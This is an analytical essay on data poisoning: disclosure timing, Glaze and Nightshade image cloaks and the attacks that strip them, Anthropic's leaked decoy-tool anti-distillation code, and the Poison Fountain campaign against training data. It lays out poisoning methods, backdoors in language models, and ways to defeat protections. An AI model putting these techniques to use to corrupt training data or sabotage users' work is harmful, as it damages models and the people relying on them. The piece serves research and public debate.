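A private warning is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Hall and colleagues think that person is harder to reach in AI than in ordinary software, because training data helps determine a model's behaviour. If a model outputs private records from its training data, for example, a researcher might need to warn the developer, the owner of the data or the people described in it, and their interests may conflict.

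Carlini and colleagues had an easier task because each dataset had a known maintainer. But the maintainers published only the lists. A poisoned dataset would harm the people who had downloaded the pictures and anyone who later used their models, and no one had a record of who they were. Private disclosure could protect future users, but warning past users to check their copies required a public announcement.

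Researchers also take a risk when they report a flaw. Hall and colleagues note that many AI companies' terms of service discourage the testing needed to find flaws, and that some developers have pressed researchers to remove findings. They also mention a suggestion that AI should follow the more guarded habits of biosecurity, since flaws in both fields can be hard to repair. That suggestion applies more to poisoned data that has already spread than to a list that its maintainer can still correct.

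### When someone else finds the same flaw

A researcher who keeps quiet cannot stop other people from finding the same flaw, and even a small monthly chance of discovery adds up. As an illustration, if an attacker had a 5% chance of finding the flaw each month, independently of other months, the chance of discovery would be 14% within three months and about 91% within four years. A short delay for repairs can therefore be sensible even when permanent secrecy is not. If the monthly chance were 50%, the chance of discovery within three months would be 88%, and the same delay would be hard to defend.

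Nobody knows how likely it was, in any given month, that someone else would discover the poisoning attacks. The public lists, the trade in expired domains and the documented Wikipedia schedule all made discovery easier. But the weakness in the image datasets had existed for years, and the researchers found no sign that anyone had exploited it.

Carlini had a clearer warning in another case that others could find the same attack. He and his colleagues found a way to extract part of a language model through a company's online service. They told OpenAI, which repaired its service before they published. Another group discovered the attack independently and published it a week later.

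Shevlane and Dafoe count an attacker's chance of discovering a flaw as a reason to publish, but not the likelihood that other researchers will publish it anyway. If every group published because others might, none would ever hold anything back. They advise researchers to ask which policy they would want the whole field to follow. On their view, the second group's discovery still counts against long secrecy, because it suggests that a capable attacker could have found the flaw too. But it gives no reason to skip the private warning, which let OpenAI make its repair before either group published.

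## Glaze and Nightshade: poison that protects artists

Unlike a dataset maintainer, who can fix a known flaw by correcting the list that everyone downloads, an illustrator who posts a picture has no control over the copies other people make of it. Some illustrators have therefore started poisoning their own work, altering each picture slightly before posting it so that a model trained on it learns something false. The best-known tools for this are Glaze and Nightshade, free programs from the Glaze Project, a group led by computer scientist Ben Zhao at the University of Chicago.

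*Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) aims to stop forgers from using image generators to copy an artist's style. A forger downloads as few as 20 pictures by one artist, fine-tunes an open image generator on them with the artist's name in the captions, and generates new pictures in that style. The fine-tuning takes less than 20 minutes on an inexpensive graphics card. Mignon Zakuga, an illustrator interviewed in Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works*, saw would-be clients leave her waiting list and use generated images instead, often in a style like hers.

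### How a cloak works

An image generator first uses a part called the feature extractor to turn each picture into a list of numbers, or features, that capture its shapes, colours and brushwork. It then learns which words go with which features. A cloak is a small edit to a picture that changes its features a lot, while people notice little or no difference.

Changes too small to see can add up to a large shift in a feature that a model computes from an image. Suppose the model computes a feature from 10,000 pixel values by adding half of them and subtracting the other half. Changing every pixel by 1, on a scale from 0 to 255, would be invisible. Raising the added pixels and lowering the subtracted ones would shift the feature by 10,000. If the directions were random, the changes would mostly cancel and shift it by only about 100. The artist's program needs a copy of a feature extractor to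 choose the right directions, and Glaze can take one from an openly released model such as Stable Diffusion.

Zhao's group had already made Fawkes, a program that cloaked photographs of faces against facial recognition. It performed poorly on art because it shifted all of a picture's features at once, and used up most of the permitted change on features such as objects and their positions, which matter little to someone copying an artist's style. Shan and colleagues needed to shift only the style, which nobody knows how to define mathematically.

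They got around this with style transfer, in which a model repaints a picture in another style and leaves the subject alone. Glaze repaints the artist's picture, for instance as a Van Gogh, and then looks for a small change that gives the original the features of the repainted version:

minimise distance(Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T))), with |δ| < p

Here x is the picture, δ is the cloak, T is the borrowed style, Ω(x, T) is the repainted picture and Φ is the feature extractor. The limit p keeps the cloak faint by capping a measure of how different the cloaked and original pictures look to people. The original and repainted pictures show the same subject, so their features differ mostly in style. The program picks T at random from styles reasonably far from the artist's own. If a forger fine-tunes a model on the cloaked pictures, the model learns to associate the artist's name with a style closer to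 T.

The team surveyed more than 1,100 members of the artistic community, showing them original art next to imitations of it. Respondents judged the protection successful 93.3% of the time when the artist had used Glaze and 4.6% of the time when the artist had not. The protection's success rate was still 87.2% when only a quarter of the artist's pictures were cloaked. It also stayed above 85% when the team tested countermeasures, including noise, compression and retraining, that a forger who knew the algorithm and the feature extractor might try.

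An ugly imitation counted as a success for the artist in these ratings. That is reasonable, since a forger can't sell a smeared picture, but it means some of the protection depended on forgers having no good way to clean up their results.

### Teaching a model that a dog is a cat

Glaze protects one artist against someone who fine-tunes a model on that artist's pictures. Nightshade targets the base model, so it affects everyone who uses that model. The Glaze team released Nightshade nearly a year after Glaze, according to VentureBeat's *Nightshade the free tool that poisons AI models is now available*.

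Nightshade uses almost the same calculation, but its target is a picture of something else. It can give a photograph of a dog, captioned as a dog, the features of a typical picture of a cat. A person who checks the photograph against its caption finds nothing wrong. A model that trains on enough of these pairs learns to draw cats when a user asks for dogs.

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) argue in *Nightshade* that this is feasible partly because most concepts are rare in training data. In LAION-Aesthetic, a dataset of 600 million pictures, more than 92% of concepts each appear in the captions of fewer than 240,000 pictures (0.04%), so a poisoner has far less clean data to overcome than the size of the dataset suggests. Clean pictures of dogs also vary a great deal, so their effects on the weights partly cancel, whereas the team designed the poisoned pictures to push the weights in one consistent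 direction.

With 50 pictures poisoned by Nightshade, 70% to 80% of a model's images of the target concept were wrong. With 200, the figure was above 84%. Simply putting false captions on pictures took 500 to 1,000 samples to work, and a filter could easily have caught them. Poisoning "fantasy art" also damaged related concepts, such as dragons and the style of the fantasy illustrator Michael Whelan. Attacking 250 concepts in one model left it unable to produce meaningful images of anything.

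Nightshade needed so few poisoned pictures partly because of how it was tested. Three of the four models were already trained, and the team updated each with 100,000 new pictures, so 100 poisoned ones made up 0.1% of the update. The team trained the fourth from scratch, and the number of poisoned pictures needed rose in proportion to the number of clean pictures related to the concept, staying at about 2% of that number. LAION-Aesthetic has about 624,000 pictures related to "dragon", so at 2%, corrupting that concept would take about 12,500 poisoned pictures. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the size of model the team tested, but it suggests that a few hundred pictures would not corrupt a large model trained from scratch.

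Extra clean data made little difference to the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. Clean data matters more against Nightshade because Nightshade has no trigger, so every ordinary picture of a dog weakens an attack on that concept.

The lack of a trigger also makes the damage easy to see. A developer who asks for a dog and gets a cat knows that something is wrong, and this suits the poisoners. Zhao told Scientific American that Nightshade could make training on scraped pictures slower and more expensive, and so encourage companies to pay for the right to use art. Developers must not be able to tell which pictures are poisoned, because they could then discard those pictures and would have no reason to pay. An artist who just wants to stay out of the dataset might still be satisfied if her picture were discarded, although discarding the poisoned documents would defeat a backdoor. She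 loses only if the developer can remove the poison and keep the picture.

### The attack of 2024

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando, Carlini and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind tried to remove the protection from pictures treated with Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth.

They chose five historical and five living artists, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 18 protected pictures by each, and generated images for ten prompts. For comparison they made a second set of imitations from the artists' unprotected pictures. Raters saw one image from each set and chose the better one, judging quality in one study and style in another. Five raters judged each pair, which gives 50 votes per artist in each study:

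success rate = votes for the imitation made from protected art / 50

A rate of 50% means the protection made no difference that raters could see, and a rate near 0% means it worked almost every time.

Glaze did worse than expected even when nobody tried to defeat it. Hönig and colleagues used a common fine-tuning script instead of the Glaze team's, and raters preferred the imitation made from protected art over one made from unprotected art 30% of the time. By their calculation, the Glaze team's results implied 10% at most. The two scripts differed only in small ways, and artists can't control which one a forger uses.

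Their most effective single method added random noise to each protected picture and then ran it through an upscaler, a generative model that sharpens images by repainting them. In the invented feature with 10,000 pixels, noise alone leaves most of the cloak's shift in place, because random changes cancel. Real feature extractors are more complicated than a sum, and noise alone did weaken the protection in these tests. The upscaler then treats the cloak's tiny changes like the noise around them and paints over both. The Glaze team had found that the protection survived compression combined with upscaling, but upscaling exaggerates the marks that compression leaves.

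The median success rate for this method was above 40% against each of the three tools. It worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2%) and living ones (43.5%). The paper also describes the best imitations as indistinguishable from those made from unprotected art, but this relies on taking the most successful of four methods for each prompt, while the comparison set got one attempt. This test is generous: if all four methods were as good as the comparison and every rater chose at random, picking the method with the most votes out of five would produce a success rate of about 72%. The single-method result is better evidence, and it is still damaging, because a cloak does little for an artist if customers prefer the forger's work to the best imitation of unprotected art more than 40% of the time.

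Most of the raters were not artists. The team had wanted to recruit artists, as the Glaze surveys did, but most of those they approached were reluctant to join a study that would expose weaknesses in the tools. The team argues that untrained raters resemble the customers a forger might win over. Protection also varied widely between artists, who have no way to check how well it works for them.

The Glaze Project confirmed that the attack largely defeated the first version of Glaze and had some effect on version 2.0. It objected that the upscaler removes the artist's own detail along with the cloak, which makes the imitation worse. According to the project, this spoils faces, textured work and high-contrast pictures, while art with flat colours and smooth surfaces is more vulnerable. The project had first tested its own version of the attack. After the researchers shared their code, it acknowledged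 that their version produced better images. It also released Glaze 2.1, with changes meant to resist the attack.

### Save now, train later

An update helps with pictures that artists have not yet posted. For pictures already online, Carlini describes a simple way to beat any cloak. A forger downloads many protected pictures, waits weeks or months until someone publishes an attack on the tool, and then trains on them. The forger doesn't need any skill at breaking cloaks. Carlini therefore considers the weakness one that nobody can patch, so he sent Zhao's group a draft to check for errors but did not delay the paper for a fix.

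Hönig and colleagues add that forgers may not have had to wait, since most of the methods in their study used tools that were available before Glaze. They also tested Glaze 2.0 and Mist 2.0, released after their study with raters, and neither stopped the attack. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) extends the criticism to other protection schemes, including some against deepfakes, and repeats the point that a defender has one chance to protect a picture.

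The Glaze Project replies that security is an ongoing battle. Virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters all fail sometimes, but people are still better off with them. Forgers harm artists every day, so a tool can do a lot of good before someone breaks it, and its makers can then repair it. The project says artists understand this and will treat their pictures again with each new version. It thinks the researchers underestimate how much trouble artists will take to protect their work.

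The comparison with spam filters is weak on Carlini's main concern, which is whether protection lasts. A filter examines each message as it arrives, so an update applies to all later mail, but a cloak has to survive every method that anyone invents for as long as a forger might want the picture. Replacing an old picture with a freshly treated one helps against people who haven't downloaded it yet, including anyone who follows a link from a list like LAION's. It doesn't protect copies that a forger or a web archive has already saved. A forger who needs only 20 pictures can also choose the ones with the oldest protection.

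The project's argument about daily harm is stronger. An imitation that takes commissions from an illustrator this year does more damage than one that appears in five years. In the Glaze survey, more than 81% of artists said that their style had changed over their careers, and half of those worried less about the theft of an old style. A cloak that lasts two years could therefore cover much of the period an artist cares about, but Hönig's team got past Glaze 2.0 so quickly that it is doubtful a cloak would last that long.

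The two sides also disagree about what artists would do without the tools. The Glaze Project interprets the paper to mean that imperfect protection is worse than none. Hönig and colleagues make a narrower claim, that a weak tool may persuade artists to publish work they would otherwise have held back. More than 95% of the artists in the Glaze survey posted their work online, and 53% of those expected to remove some of it or post less. For someone who would have posted anyway, a weak cloak takes time to apply and slightly reduces image quality, but may put off some forgers. Zakuga says that treating one picture can take hours and that she sometimes notices the changes, but she calls this a "necessary sacrifice." For someone who would have taken their pictures down, trusting a weak cloak could be a serious mistake. Neither side says how many artists are in this second group. The Glaze Project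 does warn users, on its website and elsewhere, that Glaze is not permanent and that a future method could expose pictures they have already protected.

Other protections also have problems. Gautam Kamath, a computer scientist, told Scientific American that the cloaking tools are not future-proof. He suggests software that blocks web scrapers, but Zhao says such software doesn't always stop large operations. A login page keeps out scrapers but also potential customers. Kamath and the makers of Glaze agree that artists will need clearer copyright law in the long run.

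### What closed code can hide

The Glaze Project has published most of what a forger would want to know. Its papers give the formulas, the limit on visible change and how the program picks a target style, and it links to a longer technical report. Anyone can download the programs. According to the project's *Nightshade Software User Guide*, Nightshade installs the pretrained models it needs, which are the same ones Glaze uses.

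The Glaze project says it withholds the program's source code "so as to raise the bar for adaptive attacks", which are attacks designed against a particular defence. It also says that Glaze is hard to undo because the changes differ from one picture to the next and an attacker doesn't know which ones the program made.

That second claim describes something like a key. The method is public, while the borrowed style and the exact changes are secret and vary, which is roughly what Kerckhoffs asked for. But the noise attack needs neither the key nor the code, because it obscures every faint change in the image without having to identify which ones belong to the cloak.

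The program itself also gives a lot away. A person who runs Glaze on a picture of their own has the picture before and after, and can subtract one from the other:

cloak = treated picture − original picture

Cryptographers expect a good cipher to survive an opponent who can have any message encrypted and study the result. Glaze's users can similarly cloak as many images as they like and compare each with the original. In the team's tests, cloaking an image took an average of 1.2 minutes on a graphics card, so one machine could produce 10,000 before-and-after pairs in a little over eight days. Glaze runs offline, which protects artists' privacy but also prevents the project from detecting or limiting bulk cloaking. The project could detect and limit it on WebGlaze, its invitation-only web service, but a forger can use the downloaded version instead.

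In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used the public tools to produce poisoned pictures, then trained a model on them to recognise the pattern that the tools leave behind. Their method detects a treated picture, estimates the poison in it and removes it. In their test, it identified 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. They also report that it works against Glaze and that a single model can recognise poison from several tools.

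These figures are a bigger problem for Nightshade than similar ones would be for a backdoor. A developer may lose a whole language model if a scanner wrongly flags it, but loses only one picture out of hundreds of millions if a scanner wrongly flags a clean picture. Artists also need many treated pictures to go undetected. If a filter misses one in 5,000, they would have to get 500,000 into a dataset, all aimed at the same concept, for 100 to remain. The detection rate applies to the version of Nightshade that the researchers studied, and an update might lower it until someone collects new examples. LightShed also removes the poison it finds, so a developer can keep the picture, which is the outcome artists most want to avoid.

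So withholding the code did not stop either attack, though it did cause some inconvenience. Hönig and colleagues asked for the code but could not get it, so they had to test Glaze by running the Windows program and examining its output. Secrecy may also have discouraged attackers with less time, although nobody can count them. But it also makes it harder for outsiders to check the protection on artists' behalf. Hönig's team could explain their surprising first results only because the Glaze team agreed to share its fine-tuning script.

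The project's own tests also weaken the case for secrecy. In those tests, the protection held even when the forger had full knowledge of the algorithm. If that result is sound, publishing the code should do little harm. Keeping the code closed would give artists some extra time if the result is wrong, but they can't tell how much.

The LightShed attack was released in a similar way. The paper is public, but the project page offers the code only by email request and only for research. Withholding code works better here because a forger has no public program to run and learn from. A company with good engineers could probably rebuild the method from the paper. A casual forger probably couldn't, but could still use the noise method, which needs only ordinary tools.

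The researchers say they want to help develop stronger protection and to warn artists, who had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade about 8.8 million times by 2025. "We must let creatives know that they are still at risk," Foerster told the University of Cambridge. In July 2026, the page where the Glaze Project explains the tool's limits still listed two known attacks, the noise method and an earlier one called IMPRESS, and did not mention LightShed. The current version, Glaze 2.2, adds support for newer graphics cards. Version 2.1, from 2024, is the only one that the Glaze Project's *Glaze and Nightshade* page describes as a response to an attack.

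## Two poisoning schemes of 2026: a leaked secret and a public campaign

Like artists who use Nightshade, AI companies want to stop others from training on their work without permission. They worry that competitors will distill their models. In spring 2026, Anthropic accidentally published code showing it had prepared a way to spoil recordings of its models' outputs. A few months earlier, a group of protesters had begun offering poisoned data to anyone with a website, and they wanted as much publicity as possible.

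### Decoy tools in Claude Code

Claude Code is a program that lets Anthropic's Claude models work on a programmer's files. The model can't open a file itself, so it receives a list of tools, each with a name and a description, and replies with a request to use one. The program carries out the request on the programmer's computer and sends back the result. A competitor could train its own model on recordings of many such sessions to teach it which tool to use and when.

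According to *Inside Claude Code*, the version of Claude Code that Anthropic released on 30 March 2026 included a file that let anyone reconstruct the program's source code. By 31 March, developers were reading more than 512,000 lines of it. Anthropic withdrew the release, but people had already copied the code more than 40,000 times. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, a spokesperson blamed human error in packaging and said that no sensitive customer data had leaked, but didn't mention decoy tools.

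*Claude Code's Anti-Distillation System* (2026), an analysis by the software company LocoreMind, reproduces the relevant lines of code. This code adds a field labelled "anti_distillation", which specifies "fake_tools", to the program's request to the server. The program adds the field only if its copy includes the feature, the user runs it from the command line, the model comes from an approved provider, and a switch that Anthropic controls remotely is on.

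The labels leave little doubt about the purpose, but the rest of the scheme runs on the server, whose code did not leak. LocoreMind says the server invents tool definitions and adds them to the list the model sees, so that a student model learns to call tools that don't exist. That is a reasonable guess from the labels, though the leaked code contains neither decoys nor instructions for making them.

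It is also unclear how the decoys would get into a competitor's recordings. If the server adds them after the request has left the user's computer, a recording made on that computer would include the model's replies but not the decoys themselves. The decoys would spoil the recording only if the model mentioned them or tried to use them. But if the model tried to use a decoy tool, the user's program would return an error because it doesn't have that tool, and this would interrupt paying customers' work. Anthropic may have found a way to avoid this on the server.

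Nobody outside Anthropic knows how widely the company switched the measure on. The program treats the remote switch as off if it can't get a value, but that default doesn't reveal the value Anthropic normally sent. LocoreMind says the measure is inactive in public copies because a placeholder file in the code returns "false" for every optional feature. But the placeholder only shows what the code does without Anthropic's own build system, so it can't show which features the company turned on in the copies it shipped. The Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the code contained dozens of switches for features that appeared finished but had not been released, so a switch in the code is weak evidence that anyone used it.

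There is no public evidence that a decoy ever spoiled a model, either. In Summarizer's *Anti-Distillation Mechanisms*, a collection of comments from the forum Hacker News, one commenter asked whether anyone had seen fake tool calls from a Qwen model that someone had trained on Claude's outputs, but the collection contains no answer.

### What a competitor gains from knowing

One of the commenters argues that the measure worked only while it was secret and lost its value the moment the code leaked. But it was less secret than this suggests, because the field was sent in the request. A competitor who recorded both sides of a session would have recorded the words "anti_distillation". Axios also notes that outside developers had reverse-engineered Claude Code before the leak. The leak mattered mainly to people who had kept only the model's replies or had never looked closely at the requests.

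A competitor who knows about the measure can avoid it by collecting data through a program that never requests decoys, as another commenter points out about OpenCode, a rival coding tool.

Recordings that a competitor already holds are also easy to clean, because the leak revealed the real tools as well. *Inside Claude Code* counts more than 40 of them. Suppose a competitor has recorded 100,000 tool calls, of which 1,000 are to decoys. It can remove all 1,000 by keeping only the calls to the 40 or so real tools, even if the server invents new decoy names for every session. Deleting calls that match a list of decoy names would also work, but only if those names never change.

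Varying the decoys therefore helps much less than changing a cryptographic key. An outsider can't list the valid keys of a good cipher, but can list the valid tools because the program must contain them to work. Customers can make that list longer by adding their own tools, but an outsider can also tell a decoy from a real tool because the program returns an error instead of a result.

Decoys would be harder to remove if they imitated real tool requests, for instance by asking for a real tool with a slightly wrong setting. But the program would then carry out the request, which might damage the customer's files. One commenter already complains that a paying user couldn't tell deliberate sabotage from ordinary bad performance. The leaked lines don't test for suspicious behaviour, although Anthropic could in principle use the remote switch to select particular users.

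Customers might also detect decoys from their bills, because providers charge by the token and tool definitions take up tokens. If a customer sent 20,000 tokens and the server counted 20,500, the difference would suggest that the server had added something. A commenter points out that Anthropic would have to hide the extra tokens or charge for them.

### Protection that can be public

The same code contains two measures that withhold information instead of adding false information. In the first, the server sends a cryptographically signed summary in place of the text the model writes between tool calls. When the program returns the summary on the next turn, the server restores the original, so the model still has the full text. According to a note in the code, this was a trial limited to Anthropic's employees while the company measured delays. The second is an output format that replaces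 the details of tool calls with totals. LocoreMind gives the example "Searched 1 pattern, read 2 files, ran 1 command".

Both can work after publication. A competitor who knows that the server is summarising still doesn't have the missing text. But customers don't have it either, and some of them need it to check what the model did.

Academic researchers have tried to keep the full text while making it less useful to a student. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes how the teacher chooses each token. The provider takes a small stand-in for the competitor's model and makes a second copy with its weights shifted slightly in the direction that makes it worse at a task. It then scores each possible next token:

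score = (ln p_teacher) / τ + λ × (ln p_worse − ln p_stand-in) / ε

Here p is the probability each model gives to the token, τ controls how randomly the teacher chooses, ε is the size of the shift in the weights, and λ sets the strength of the protection. The second term raises the score of tokens that the worse copy prefers. For example, if the teacher gives two words equal probability, τ is 1, and the second term adds 0.7 to one of them, that word becomes about twice as likely as the other, since e^0.7 is about 2. A student that imitates many such choices moves towards the worse copy.

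No single word is false, so a competitor cannot filter the output against a list of valid names. But the teacher sometimes outputs a word it otherwise would not have, and a high λ makes its answers worse. Decoy tools would avoid this problem only if they were visible to the model and it still did not use them.

A company could in theory also use a hidden signal like the one in *Phantom Transfer*, which can survive filtering by a well-informed defender. But that study covers attackers who plant a trait, and making a student model generally less capable may be harder than giving it a preference.

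### A public supply of faulty code

Poison Fountain gives website owners text and code to pass on to AI crawlers. The press reported its launch in January 2026, while *Anti-AI in the Wild* dates its release to December 2025. The 250-document study inspired Poison Fountain, but its aim is much broader than planting one backdoor.

In a statement quoted by Futurism, the project agrees with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens humanity and says it wants to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." A person involved told The Register that regulation could not stop a technology that had already spread around the world, and that this left "weapons", including Poison Fountain.

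According to the same source, the project's members work for major US AI companies. The source is anonymous, and no public evidence confirms the claim. If it is true, the members may know which poison their employers' filters miss, which could make the project more effective. One developer does most of the project's publicly visible work. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found that this person wrote 53.6% of the posts with a known author in the project's Reddit community and 22.9% of the comments. This pattern would fit either a person working alone or a single spokesperson for a group of insiders.

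The website owners who take part have little control over the poison. The developer announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026, and each took effect without the owners doing anything. In *Poison Fountain*, a Hacker News thread that atomic128 started, one commenter warned that an owner who blindly passes on another server's responses could end up hosting something much worse than bad code.

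### How much of it gets through

The only published measurements of the poison come from *Anti-AI in the Wild*. In August 2026, the researchers collected 2,000 responses from the public feed, 98.0% of them unique. Three people checked a sample of 322 for false facts, broken logic, and invented or misused programming commands. They found at least one such error in 66.5% of the code and 69.6% of the prose.

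The researchers then ran the responses through public filters. The filter that selects training code for StarCoder2, a family of open models that write code, kept 93.6% of the poisoned code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Of the code it kept, 65.2% was faulty, so filtering had hardly changed the proportion. Results for prose depended on the filter:

| Text | FineWeb filter | C4 filter | DCLM filter |
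|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% kept | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

The filters removed much of the poison because it looked like technical documentation, not because it was wrong. They removed genuine documentation at similar or higher rates.

This contradicts some confident predictions in the Hacker News thread. In the tests, the poisoned prose was more predictable than ordinary web text, with a median perplexity of 31 against 42, whereas one commenter had said that old statistical measures of predictability would easily catch it. The same commenter suggested asking a small language model whether the text made sense. The researchers gave six language models the same instructions as the human checkers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the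 human checkers ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the human checkers' agreement with each other was 0.92.

But passing a filter helps only if a crawler collects the page. The researchers searched Common Crawl for the first half of 2026 and found 14 captures of Poison Fountain's output, ten of code and four of prose, all from the developer's own feed. The one independent site they could check was not in the archive. They may have missed others, because the feed generates a new response to every request and a search for known text can't find copies on undisclosed sites. StarCoder2's training code also comes from repositories, not web pages, so the 93.6% applies only if someone uploads the poison to a repository.

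Few people seem to have used Poison Fountain. Of 45 Reddit threads that mention it, about 12 include a claim that someone had deployed it. Across the 25 communities in the study, posts mentioned it 64 times and Nightshade 465 times.

The researchers did not train a model on the poison, and no published study up to December 2026 has shown that it damaged one. Even if a model has got worse since January, that does not show the poison was the cause, because developers change many other things between versions.

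### Many different errors

Souly and colleagues' 250 documents all taught the same response to the same trigger, so their result doesn't show that a few hundred pages from Poison Fountain would do any harm. A Hacker News commenter asked how poison that is different every time could achieve any particular aim, which is a serious difficulty for the project.

One sample in the thread gave the Earth's radius as 7,381 kilometres instead of about 6,371. Suppose 10,000 web pages give the correct figure and a model learns to give the most common one. Poisoners who all used the same wrong figure would need just over 10,000 pages to make the model give it. If they spread their pages evenly over 500 wrong figures, they would need about five million pages to make the model give any of them. Varying the errors makes the poison harder to recognise, but makes each error easier for clean data to outweigh.

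Different errors can still have something in common, so training on thousands of them could make a model more careless in general. Training on insecure code had a similar effect in Betley and colleagues' experiment, where the model misbehaved on unrelated subjects. But every example in their dataset was insecure, whereas a web crawl would mix the poison with an enormous amount of ordinary code.

NIST cites an estimate of 11 trillion training tokens for a large model. Poison would need 11 billion tokens to make up 0.1% of that, or 11 million documents after filtering if each had 1,000 tokens. Crawlers would have to collect about 22 million documents at the C4 filter's survival rate, or about 11 billion at DCLM's. The 14 captures in six months are far below either figure, though nobody has established that 0.1% would be enough or that so much would be needed.

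### Protest and collateral harm

Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI is data poisoning a new form* (2026) compares data poisoning with civil disobedience and with workers' sabotage, such as hotel staff putting salt in sugar bowls. Sabotage is the better comparison because each poisoned page has to pass for a genuine one, even though Poison Fountain announces its campaign openly. Rosa Parks, another of the 2026 piece's examples, refused to give up her seat in full view of the people she was defying.

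TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns that poisoning may harm the wrong people, because large companies filter and test their data while specialised systems in hospitals or banks may use narrower datasets with fewer checks. A Hacker News commenter argues that the big developers will carry on regardless and their models will only become less safe. Another replies that people should lose trust in the models' answers anyway, and a third argues that any delay gives opponents time to act.

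The argument for delay depends on the poison being strong enough to slow developers down. If it is too weak for that but still gets some bad code into a smaller model, users are harmed and the project gains nothing. The project's aim also makes it difficult to limit who is harmed. An artist who cloaks a picture can at least say that only people who train on it are affected, while faulty code can end up in software used by people who have never heard of the dispute.

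Other protesters aim at crawlers or search tools. Iocaine is meant to make scraping uneconomic by serving crawlers nonsense (Alden, 2026, *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine*). This might work because it keeps crawlers busy. In a test reported in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, a crawl of an ordinary test site ended after 395 requests, but a crawler sent to iocaine still had 5,053 addresses waiting after 1,500 requests. The tactic doesn't need to fool a filter, because the crawler's owner loses time and bandwidth even if every page is later discarded.

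AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that members of a Reddit group got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can repeat a page it has just retrieved, so this doesn't show that anyone poisoned a model's training. Wilkowski's *AI poisoning* (2026) gives a similar case, in which Google's AI search described a cat that wore a top hat and spoke Cantonese. Wilkowski accepts that such tricks expose the systems' limits but doubts that they amount to resistance to the exploitation of creative work.

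### When the target can collect the same feed

Anthropic's decoys were meant for competitors who didn't know about them. Poison Fountain gave up secrecy because it had to recruit website owners publicly. As a result, AI developers can visit its feed as often as they like and collect examples of the poisoned data they need to remove. Several Hacker News commenters joked that the project was doing the companies' data cleaning for them.

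Defenders of the project reply that another language model writes each response, so no fixed pattern will match them all. But a developer could train a classifier to recognise features typical of the generator's output, much as LightShed learned to recognise Nightshade, without finding the mistake in each document as the human checkers did. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found some crude features: the poisoned code files had a median of 130 lines, compared with 66 in an ordinary code dataset, and 41 of 50 prose samples read like technical documentation. Many unpoisoned files share these features, so a useful classifier would need subtler ones. Nobody has published such a classifier for Poison Fountain, and the 93.6% survival rate comes from a filter that wasn't designed to catch it.

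Frequent updates force a developer to collect new examples, but they can't change a page that a crawler has already saved. A developer that samples the feed every week will have examples from the same version as the pages archived that week. The developer can also request a suspicious page twice, once as a crawler and once as an ordinary visitor. If the site serves poison only to crawlers, the two copies will differ, and the developer can discard the page without knowing what is wrong with it.

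Recruiting more websites therefore helps less than it seems to if they all pass on the same feed. A classifier that catches 99% of the feed's output will catch about 99% of it on each of a thousand sites, so the sites would need 100 times as many pages to make up for the filtering.

A thousand independent generators would be much harder to deal with. *Anti-AI in the Wild* includes a small example, a nonsense generator that a blogger built for their own website. The FineWeb filter kept 69.1% of its archived pages, compared with 3.0% of those from Nepenthes, a better-known generator, mainly because the blogger's pages were formatted like ordinary articles. Its weakness was repetition, with only 55 different documents in 179 captures. Still, a developer who had studied only the well-known tools would have had no examples of its output. A large campaign can make up for some of the lost secrecy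 if participants write their own poison and keep the details private, but that is much more to ask of a website owner than passing on someone else's.
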